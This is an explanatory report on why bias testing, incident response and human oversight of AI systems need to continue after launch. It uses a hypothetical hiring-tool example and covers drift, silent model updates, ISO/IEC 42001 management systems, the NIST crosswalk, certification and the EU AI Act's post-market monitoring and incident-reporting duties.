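# Bias testing, incident response and human oversight of AI as ongoing processes

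## Why is one review before launch not enough?

Organisations use bias testing, incident response and human oversight to try to keep an AI system from harming the people it affects. A bias test measures whether the system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people, such as men and women. Incident response means finding a failure in the system, containing it and removing its cause. Human oversight means that people with enough information, time and authority check the system's output, override it or stop the system. Shortly before launch, organisations often test the system, write a plan for failures and name someone to oversee it, then never revisit these arrangements while the system runs.

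That would do if the system and everything around it stayed as they were on the day of the test. Usually something moves.

### The terms, and an example

Deployment is the period after launch, when a system is in real use. The provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The provider may rent the underlying model from a larger AI company, which leaves the deployer two steps away from the model it relies on. Monitoring is any measurement of the system, its users or its effects during deployment, whether constant or at intervals. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition, written for the US standards agency NIST. Drift is a change in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy since it was tested. An incident is an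 event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, though laws and databases differ on exactly what counts.

A hypothetical employer buys a tool to screen job applicants. Each month 500 people apply, 400 from group A and 100 from group B. At launch the tool selects 80 from group A and 20 from group B, which is 20% of each. The selection-rate ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, is therefore 1.0. Some months later the supplier updates the tool, and it now selects 80 from group A but only 14 from group B. The ratio falls to 14% divided by 20%, or 0.70, which is below the 0.8 commonly used as a warning line in US employment practice, known as the four-fifths rule. Nobody has told the employer about the update. A busy recruiter could easily overlook the drop in the monthly total from 100 to 94, and the ratio in the employer's test report is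 still 1.0.

A monthly count would reveal the fall, but it helps applicants only if someone treats the fall as an incident. This means switching the tool off or restoring the earlier version, finding out what the update changed, and reconsidering the people it turned down. A recruiter who reads a sample of the rejections may notice the problem before anyone does the count, and only someone with authority can decide to stop the tool. So monitoring finds problems, incident response acts on them, and overseers do some of both. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) formally models part of how these practices depend on each other. In its model of a firm that evaluates a live AI system, evaluation has no value if the firm cannot adjust its repairs to the findings, however often it tests and however large its samples.

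### How a system that passed its review goes wrong

A test before launch uses applicants the employer already has on file, but next year's applicants may come from different places and have different work histories. From March to August 2026, Zhang and Esposito studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Software and engineering roles rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's postings to 44% for August's. Zhang and Esposito could not determine from the data whether this affected the quality of the interviews, but a test in March would have covered a different mix of applicants from those Zara interviewed in August.

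The supplier may change the model without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine companies that sell access to their models disclose about changes after release. Customers request a model by name, but the name may be an alias that the company can point at a newer model. One alias, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Other names are meant to refer to a fixed version, but outsiders could not confirm at any of the nine companies that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety tests. Much of what shapes an answer also lies outside the model, in standing instructions, content filters and the rules that route a request to one model or another, and a company can change any of these without changing the name.

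There is some direct evidence that a chatbot can change while its name stays the same. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked the chatbot Sonnet 5 every day when its knowledge ended. On six days in September 2026 it answered August 2026 instead of January, and on those days it also wrote and judged differently, which suggests that another model or configuration was running under the same name. Users could have noticed only by asking the chatbot about itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a larger shift, found by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

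A hiring product may gain a new bias when its provider switches to a new model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name, with 24,024 pairs per model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced applicants with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favored applicants with distinctively Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap. These figures compare separate models and don't show how any one hiring product changed. But when a provider replaces the model in its product, its customers' old bias test describes a model they no longer use.

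Staff also find new uses for a tool. A recruiter who likes the screening tool may start using it to rank internal candidates for promotion, which nobody tested it for. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a hospital division at the start and end of a two-month pilot. Early on, clinicians used the model mainly for clinical reasoning and administrative tasks; by the end, their use had shifted towards documentation, summaries and research. Only 20 people answered the first survey and 17 the second, so the size of the shift is uncertain. But it happened within two months, and a yearly review could leave a similar change unexamined for much longer than that.

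A slower problem is that the tool's decisions shape the data the employer gets back. The employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. The 86 group B applicants whom the tool now rejects each month leave no record of how they would have performed, so a wrong rejection never shows up as an error. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically and shows that simple ways of working around the missing outcomes do not guarantee fairness. If the provider retrains the tool on the employer's past selections, the skew can pass into the next version. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a loop in which a group that a system serves badly stops turning up, and may disappear from the candidate pool altogether. The selection-rate ratio does not detect this loss. If group B applications halve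 to 50 and the tool selects 7, the ratio is still 0.70, although half as many people from group B get through.

A test before launch can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the tool misreads one application in 2,000, perhaps because of an unusual diploma format. A test on 500 applications has about a 78% chance of containing no such case. The employer receives 6,000 applications a year, so the fault would affect about three people. At micro1, whose agent held roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week, a fault with the same frequency would affect 16 to 45 people every week. Even zero failures in 500 cases is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.6%, or 36 of the employer's applicants in a year.

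### What a controlled test misses

A test before launch is small and uses a fixed group of people, one version of the system and a set task. Its results affect no one, so feedback cannot build up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in such tests and in the real world, and concludes that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every future failure. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, usually tests a model by itself, while the live system includes data feeds, other software and the people who act on the output.

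Good overall results can hide failures in particular areas. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) reports on a system that finds and sorts articles for humanitarian work. Four months after launch, it was surfacing 3.6 times as many relevant articles as its predecessor. But for English articles on food security, its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, had fallen from 0.679 in testing to 0.014 in use. The same can happen with hiring tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4 million real applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the outcomes counted as adverse impact on Black applicants under US employment standards. A provider that tests only on pooled data could miss this disparity because it occurs in particular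 positions.

Many AI systems also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which makes any two tests harder to compare. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, put 25 programming prompts to several models, three to five times each, and some answers passed every check in one run and failed in another. One database function passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next. The team suspected an unannounced update, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could also explain the result. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% at which the same version of an older OpenAI model gave a different answer when a question was repeated. At 7%, a tool that screened the same 100 group B applicants twice would reach a different decision on about seven of them without any update. Changes in both directions would partly cancel, but seven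 is close enough to the six lost selections in the example that a single month's count cannot establish a real change in the tool.

In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), researchers had AI models rate the same résumés repeatedly. Most models rated them consistently, but a few did not. Résumé order can also affect the result. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), all four language models picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when it came second. A launch test that always used one order would miss this effect, and a later change in how the employer's software sorts its files could alter who gets an interview.

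### A case from hospitals

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each had met its acceptance criteria before launch, and nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use during the study. The results use two measures, AUROC and calibration slope. AUROC is the chance that a system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The calibration slope compares predicted risks with what happened. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the estimates are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

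| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after six months of use | Slope before launch | Slope after six months of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The sepsis system, which warns staff of a dangerous reaction to infection, is the clearest case. In its first six months, the AUROC, which measures how well the system ranks patients by risk, fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the calibration slope had already dropped to 0.86. A hospital that monitored only the ranking would have seen almost nothing wrong. But staff act when a risk estimate crosses a threshold, so distorted estimates can change which patients set off an alert even if their ranking stays the same.

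The decline had little to do with patient demographics. It was much more closely associated with missing or late data, such as vital signs or laboratory results that had not reached the system when it made its prediction. Hospital routines had changed while the model stayed the same. These are associations within one organisation, and Kopanitsa did not measure whether any patient was harmed.

AI systems do not always get worse after launch. *High Time for Pathology AI* discusses a much-quoted finding by Vela and colleagues that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, and warns against reading that figure as the share of medical tools that will do so. After correcting for differences between human raters, Zhang and Esposito found that the quality index of Zara, the interviewing agent, rose by 0.53 standard deviations in five months. A launch report on Zara would also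 have become out of date, because it would have understated the agent's later quality.

### What "ongoing" can mean

An ongoing process can measure constantly, check at fixed intervals, or check when something happens. Constant measurement suits signals that take little effort to collect. In Kopanitsa's hospitals, missing and late inputs were visible at the moment of each prediction. Confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days, and outcomes for the diagnostic system took 2 to 8 weeks. The employer could log every selection as it happens, but it would wait months to learn how the new hires perform.

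Fixed intervals suit tests that need human judgement or a batch of cases. The length of the interval determines how long a fault can last. In the example, group B loses six selections a month. If each test catches the fault, quarterly testing limits the loss to about 18 selections and yearly testing to about 72.

The faster a system drifts, the shorter the interval between checks should be. Zhang and Esposito model quality as drifting randomly. If *P* is the uncertainty (as a variance) left after the last check and each week adds variance *q*, the uncertainty after *s* weeks is *P* + *qs*. The old result stops being informative when this reaches *D*², where *D* is the smallest change that the firm would want to know about, so it lasts (*D*² − *P*)/*q* weeks. For Zara, they set *D* at 0.20 standard deviations, the largest change around any logged release, and found that a result lasted about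 five weeks. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1 to 21 weeks, partly because quality moved in a few jumps. One jump, in late May, matched nothing in the firm's change log. It could have come from an unrecorded change, a silent update by the supplier or a shift in the applicants, and the data could not distinguish between them. When sampling error is small, the best interval under the same model is √(2*c*/*κq*), where *c* is the cost of a check and *κ* the weight of the harm, so the interval halves if *q* is four times as large.

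Checks triggered by events don't have to wait for a scheduled date. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers should fully re-evaluate a model after a marked change in its abilities or refusals, update its documentation after a measurable shift in behaviour, and log a disclosure after a change to components such as filters or instructions. These checks depend on someone noticing the event. The employer in the example did not hear about the update, so a rule to retest after every update would not have prompted a test. Only a check at fixed intervals or a running count would have caught the fall to 0.70. The employer does know when it opens a new recruitment channel, gives the tool a new task or receives a complaint, so it can retest then without notice from the provider.

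## How does an AI management system make review recur?

Even if the employer writes all these checks into a plan, someone has to carry them out next year, and someone else has to notice if they aren't done. An organisation makes that happen through an AI management system, which is a set of policies, roles, records and recurring checks rather than a piece of software.

The main international standard for such systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. The standard, ISO's *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (2023), covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI, so the employer and its provider could each adopt it. It has the same layout as the ISO standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that follows one of those already has many of the processes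 it needs. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, mapped the requirements of 42001 onto its existing management systems, with metrics for its AI assistant and an internal audit programme.

### The loop

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) traces through clauses 4 to 10 of the standard. An organisation first decides which AI systems to cover, who is responsible for them, which risks it will accept and how it will control the rest. It then runs the systems under those controls, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The corrections usually change the plan, and the cycle starts again.

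Most of the planning depends on a risk assessment. Clause 6.1.2 requires a method that gives consistent, comparable results when the organisation repeats it. If the employer counted only interviews as selections one year and added places on a reserve list the next, it could not tell whether its ratio had changed. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes. ISO 42001 Consultant, an advisory website, gives examples such as changes to the AI system, to where the organisation uses it and to regulation.

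An impact assessment covers how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. Clause 8.4 also requires it to be repeated. For example, the employer could foresee a recruiter misusing the screening tool to rank candidates for promotion.

Under clause 9.1, the organisation decides what to monitor and measure, by what method and when. ISO's definition of performance includes the results of both the AI system and the management system, so the employer has to check whether the tool treats applicants fairly and whether anyone is doing the monthly count. Clause 9.2 adds an internal audit, in which someone independent of the work compares what the organisation does with its own rules and with the standard. Outsiders can do this on the organisation's behalf. Clause 9.3 requires the most senior managers to review the whole management system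 at planned intervals.

These checks may reveal a nonconformity, the standard's term for a failure to meet a requirement. Under Clause 10.2, the organisation must deal with the failure and its consequences, then consider a corrective action, which removes the cause so that the failure does not recur. Switching the tool off stops the harm but does not remove the cause, so it would not count as a corrective action.

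ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to repeat each of these activities, but the organisation chooses how often. Either a monthly or a yearly risk assessment could conform.

The standard's Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, and ISO notes in the definition that a control may not have the effect its owner intended. Four of them matter most once a system is in use:

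- A.6.2.6, on operation and monitoring, covers how the organisation runs and watches the live system.
- A.6.2.8 covers event logs. AvISO's *AI system recording of event logs*, a consultancy's guide, explains that the organisation must keep them at least while the system is in use. They can record the time of each use, the data that went in and any output outside the intended range.
- A.3.3 requires a way for people to report concerns about what the organisation is doing with AI.
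- A.8.4 requires a plan for telling users about incidents.

An organisation doesn't have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares its own list of controls with the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has chosen and justifies leaving out the others. The University of Edinburgh's *Implementation of 42001*, a set of lecture slides, points out that the controls place requirements on the process but leave many details undefined, and that the guidance in Annex B mostly uses "should". For example, control A.6.2.6 would require the employer to monitor its tool, but not to calculate a selection-rate ratio.

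### The NIST framework

Many organisations, especially in the United States, start instead from the AI Risk Management Framework that NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary and nobody certifies against it. It groups outcomes for an organisation to achieve into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture. Map covers what the system is for and whom it could affect, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it finds.

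NIST has published a crosswalk that maps each outcome to the final draft of 42001. The table shows the rows that concern live systems. Numbers beginning with B refer to the guidance in Annex B, which is numbered to match the controls in Annex A.

| NIST outcome | What it covers | Matching parts of 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.5 | Ongoing monitoring and periodic review of risk management, including how often | Repeated risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment (8.2, 8.3, 8.4) |
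| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring the system's behaviour in production | Monitoring and measurement (9.1), operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6), event logs (B.6.2.8) |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluating fairness and bias | Impact on individuals and groups (B.5.4), impact on society (B.5.5) |
| Measure 3.1 | Regularly tracking known, unanticipated and emerging risks | The management system as a whole (4.4), repeated risk and impact assessment (8.2, 8.4) |
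| Manage 2.3 | Responding to a previously unknown risk | Nonconformity and corrective action (10.2), risk planning (6.1.1 to 6.1.3) |
| Manage 2.4 | Overriding or switching off a system that departs from its intended use | Development processes (B.6.1.3), technical documentation (B.6.2.7), information for users (B.8.2), intended use (B.9.4) |
| Manage 4.1 | Monitoring plans after deployment, including appeals, override and incident response | Internal audit (9.2.1), operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6), external reporting (B.8.3), customers (B.10.4) |
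| Manage 4.3 | Tracking, communicating and recovering from incidents and errors | Inputs to management review (9.3.2), operation and monitoring (B.6.2.6), information for interested parties (B.8.5) |

The two documents agree closely on monitoring and on repeated risk assessment. But the row on bias points only to the impact assessment, not to clause 9.1 or the control on operation and monitoring. The word "regularly" also appears in NIST's outcome on evaluating safety risks but not in its outcome on fairness. An organisation that followed the crosswalk literally might monitor accuracy every week but check for bias only at each impact assessment. The broader outcomes, Govern 1.5 and Measure 3.1, do cover bias if the organisation has listed it as a risk. The safest course for the employer is to add the ratio to its list of things to measure under clause 9.1.

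The crosswalk's match is also weak on stopping a system. Manage 2.4 asks for working mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for switching a system off, but the crosswalk pairs it with four controls on documentation, use and development, none of which is mainly about stopping a system. The employer would do well to use NIST's wording here. The crosswalk also contains a few errors, such as labelling control B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another, so anyone building on it needs to check it against the published standard.

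### The fall to 0.70

Suppose the employer has adopted ISO/IEC 42001. Its plan lists bias against applicants as a risk, sets 0.8 as the lowest acceptable selection-rate ratio, assigns the monthly count to an analyst in human resources, and authorizes the head of recruitment to suspend the tool. The standard requires that someone hold the relevant responsibilities and that a designated manager approve the plan and accept any remaining risk, but it doesn't prescribe the particular choices in this example.

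In the month of the update, the analyst records only 14 selections from group B and a ratio of 0.70. This result is a nonconformity that somebody has to respond to, but only because the employer had set a written minimum of 0.8.

The analyst checks the figures against the event logs and takes them to the head of recruitment. A single low month could be chance, so the first checks are simple. Recruiters read the 86 rejected applications from group B, and the head of recruitment asks the provider whether anything has changed. The provider confirms the update. The head of recruitment then suspends the tool until the provider has restored the earlier version, and the recruiters reinstate any applicants the tool should have selected.

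That repairs the damage but leaves the cause in place. The update lowered the ratio, but the employer's arrangements had allowed a version it had never tested to screen real applicants. The corrective action is to change those arrangements. The employer asks for a contract term requiring notice of every update, and it keeps a set of past applications to run through each new version before accepting it. Annex A's controls on suppliers (A.10.3) and on dividing responsibilities with them (A.10.2) support this. A small customer may not get the contract term, but it could still run the saved set every month, whether or not the provider has announced an update.

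To check the fix, the analyst runs that month's 500 applications through the restored version. If it selects about 20 from group B, the update probably explains the fall. If it selects about 14, the applicants were different that month or something else has changed, and the analyst has to keep looking for the cause. The analyst then watches the live ratio for several months, because a tool that still selected only 14% of group B would reach 0.8 or better by chance in about three months out of ten.

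Later in the year, the internal auditor picks this case and follows it from the first record to the new contract. The auditor should also look at some months when nothing happened, because a busy analyst is most likely to have skipped the count then.

Senior managers see the case at their next review. If the analyst reports only the annual ratio, they may miss the problem, because eleven months with 20 selections from group B and one month with 14 give a ratio of 0.975 for the year. They also need the monthly figures, the number of people whom the tool wrongly rejected, and whether the provider has agreed to give notice. They can then decide whether to keep the tool, pay for more human review of rejections, or accept the remaining risk for another year.

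### Setting the date of the next review

An organisation can tie a review to a date, to an event or to a number crossing a line.

Scheduling reviews by date means that nobody has to notice a change or problem first. It also makes them easy to audit, because an auditor can check whether each review took place when it was due. But the schedule doesn't respond to what the tool is doing. If the employer reviews the tool every January, an update in February can go unexamined for eleven months.

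Reviews triggered by events put the effort where something has changed, and sometimes the organisation can test before the change reaches anyone. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard on impact assessment, takes this approach. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025* summarises the timing as assessment at design, at deployment, and again after significant changes such as a new use, new data or a new legal context. But an organisation can't respond to a change it doesn't know about, and the employer in the example never heard about the update. People can also disagree about what counts as significant. If a provider makes a small change every week, fifty of them could add up to a different product even if nobody would call any one of them significant.

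A threshold works whatever the cause of a change, and it would have caught the silent update. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025) lists a similar device, the retraining trigger, as one way to maintain a system's performance as its data drifts. But the monthly numbers are small, so the ratio varies by chance. If the tool's true selection rate is 20% for both groups and each applicant's result is independent of the others, the ratio will still fall below 0.8 in about one month in six, which means roughly two false alarms a year. And if the true rate for group B drops to 14%, the ratio will fall below 0.8 in only about seven months out of ten.

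Pooling three months of data helps with both problems. False alarms fall to about one three-month period in twenty, and the employer detects a real drop to 14% about eight times in ten. But it must wait three months for the result, by which time group B has lost about 18 selections. With a lower line, the employer would also have fewer false alarms, but it would miss more real drops. It can partly avoid this trade-off by matching its response to the strength of the evidence, as it did above. After a low month, it spends a few hours reading and sends the provider a question. Suspension follows if these steps reveal a problem or if the three-month figure is also low.

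A threshold also covers only what someone has chosen to measure, and the ratio would not show a fall in applications from group B. The employer therefore needs all three kinds of trigger: the monthly count checked against the 0.8 threshold, a retest whenever it learns of an update or gives the tool a new task, and a full yearly assessment in which someone asks whether the ratio is still the right thing to measure.

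### Certification

An organisation can follow 42001 without being certified. If it wants outside confirmation, it hires a certification body, which is a company that audits management systems. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. BSI (2026), a British certification body, announced in March 2026 that it held accreditation for 42001 from three accreditation bodies, in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

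In the first stage of the first audit, auditors review the documents and the organisation's readiness. In the second, they check whether people do what the documents describe. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The auditors work from samples. At the employer, they might check three of the twelve monthly counts, follow the 0.70 case through to the change of contract, and ask a recruiter how to report a concern. They would not normally run their own bias test.

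Yearly surveillance audits are infrequent compared with how fast some systems change. Zhang and Esposito estimated that a test result for Zara, the interviewing agent, stayed informative for about five weeks. An audit therefore cannot replace the organisation's own checks, but it can establish whether the organisation has kept them up since the last visit.

For the first year and a half, certifiers had no rules specific to AI management systems. In July 2025 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). An auditor now needs at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of audit training. The audit team as a whole must know about bias in AI. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident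 that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed, as the employer's case would require.

The rest of 42006 mostly protects auditors' independence and access. A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, do their internal audits or subcontract the certification work. If a client withholds confidential material, such as source code or raw data, the certifier must decide whether it can do a proper audit without it. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead. A lead auditor must have taken part in at least three audits against 42001. Few people had done so when the rules came out, so three information security audits count instead during a transition period that can run into 2027. Some current lead auditors may therefore have learned the job on information security audits.

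Quinn reported in the technology news site DIGIT that BSI presented the new rules as a way to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. BSI sells certification, so it gains if customers distrust its unaccredited competitors. Its concern may still be valid, because without common rules buyers have little way to tell a careful audit from a cursory one.

### How many organisations have adopted it

Certification is still at an early stage. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, describes the evidence on adoption as thin because accredited certification only began in 2024 and 2025. The ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid accredited certificates, first included 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports in *ISO Survey 2025* that there were more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards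 surveyed at the end of 2025. About 2.95 million of these were for three older standards, on quality, environmental management and workplace safety. The remaining 330,000 or so cover 42001 and every other standard in the survey, so 42001 accounts for about a tenth of the total at most, and probably far less.

The number may now grow faster in Europe. The European standards organisation CEN approved 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 without changing the text, and ISO's European edition set a September 2026 deadline for national bodies to adopt it. These steps do not make it law, and *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems (2026)* warns that a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU AI Act.

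Certificates also differ in how much they cover, because each organisation sets the boundaries of its own management system. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, obtained one in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. The certificate it announced covered four named services, so a customer who built a hiring tool on another AWS service could not rely on it. Even if the tool were built on one of the four, the certificate would not cover the tool itself.

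### What a certificate is worth

The main criticism of 42001 is that a certificate attests to an organisation's process and does not establish that any one of its AI systems is safe or fair. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes 42001 as a management-system standard rather than a technical specification for individual systems. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI in physical machines such as robotaxis, where auditing whether an organisation meets the management-system requirements is a different job from evaluating the machine.

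The standard contains no minimum selection-rate ratio, so the employer could have set its own minimum at 0.6. The analyst would then have recorded 0.70 as acceptable, the auditor would have found the count done on time, and senior managers would have seen a process in good order. A competent auditor might well ask how the employer arrived at 0.6, particularly as 42001 requires a commitment to meet applicable legal requirements. But that would depend on the auditor and on whether the audit sample included this tool.

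Defenders of the standard can reply that the certificate does not guarantee anything about products. ISO 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. Anyone who wants assurance about a product can also ask for product certification, which ISO notes can include an audit of the management system. *CEDAR-42001* proposes another combination, pairing each audit finding with a separate technical diagnosis that does not change the finding.

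A more positive reason to certify the process is that a tool can change after it is certified. A certificate of fairness for the employer's tool would have been accurate on launch day and wrong after the update. Monthly counts under a management system would give the employer some chance of noticing. The introduction to ISO 42001 gives a related reason, that systems which keep learning during use need special care to keep their use responsible as their behaviour changes.

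This is a good answer to the complaint that the certificate covers the wrong thing, but it assumes that the process works, and an audit shows only that the organisation carries it out. The certificate does not show whether organisations with such systems do less harm, which is an empirical question. An employer choosing between two screening tools should treat a provider's certificate as a reason to expect that records exist, and ask to see the scope, the statement of applicability, and the latest selection rates for jobs like its own, with the date and the version of the tool.

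## What does the law require after an AI system is released?

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but employers must follow the law. The most detailed rules on what must happen after release are in the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed the stage that matters most for hiring tools. Other rules in Europe, California and New York cover the developers of the most capable models.

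### How the AI Act's duties fit together

The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products, such as medical devices, that the EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate. Others stand alone, and Annex III lists the uses that make them high-risk. Employment is one of these uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. The employer's screening tool would almost certainly be high-risk.

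The AI Act gives most of the duties to the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole law with this year's changes marked. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. The process starts with the risks the provider can foresee and adds any that emerge from data on real use. Some of that data comes from the logs that the system must record automatically under Article 12. Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Article 17 requires a quality management system with written procedures for testing, changes to the system, monitoring and incident reporting.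 The procedures must state how often the provider repeats its tests.

Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on it throughout its lifetime, a duty called post-market monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 72*, an online text of the amended law, requires the provider to do this "actively and systematically", so it can't just wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and it must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

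The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The employer would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using the tool at work, and tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

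If the employer has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the employer must suspend its use. The employer must also tell the provider and the national market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, without undue delay.

If these duties had applied when the selection-rate ratio fell to 0.70, the employer would have told the provider, which could then have checked its other customers' results. Fifty such customers would together have 5,000 group B applicants a month, so a fall that one employer could mistake for chance would be unmistakable within weeks. The provider would have added the finding to its risk assessment and corrected the update for all its customers.

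The Act requires the employer to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use", but it doesn't tell the employer to calculate a selection-rate ratio. If the instructions don't mention selection rates either, it is unclear whether the monthly count is compulsory. The employer may also lack the data. If groups A and B are ethnic groups, it has to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU privacy law specially protects.

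Deployers can now use the AI Act as a legal basis for processing such data to find and correct bias, which previously only providers of high-risk systems could do. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made this change by adding Article 4a. Deployers can use the data only if the processing is strictly necessary and no other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough. They must restrict access, delete the data afterwards and not pass it to anyone else. So the employer could not send its provider a list of applicants by ethnic origin, though it could presumably send the monthly totals. Article 4a does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

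### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

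The provider has to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Limit | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 2 days | A widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
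| 10 days | A death; here a suspected link is enough |
| 15 days | Any other serious incident |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If an update to the screening tool led to unlawful discrimination at one employer, the provider would have 15 days to report it, but it might have only two if the same happened at customers in three countries. The reporting period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the provider could lose part of that time before hearing anything. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities.

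The provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the example, restoring the earlier version was the obvious way to protect applicants, but the provider would need to keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification.

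Some providers report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, and the European Parliament and Council made it the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It can fine these providers for breaching any part of the Act that applies to them. For other providers, the penalty for a missed report depends on national law, because the Act's general list of fines does not name Articles 72 and 73. The supplier in the example would report to a national authority because it rents its model from another company.

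Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, fall outside the definition because an incident must lead to one of the listed harms. If the employer tests the update on its saved applications, finds the bias and refuses to install it, Article 73 does not require a report because nobody has lost a job. The deployer's separate duty to warn about risks may still apply if the tool is already in use. That duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring near-miss reports for high-risk systems.

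It is harder to say when biased hiring becomes a serious incident. A ratio of 0.70 doesn't by itself breach EU law, because an employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages one group. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but it released a draft with a reporting template on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It appears not to have published a final version yet.

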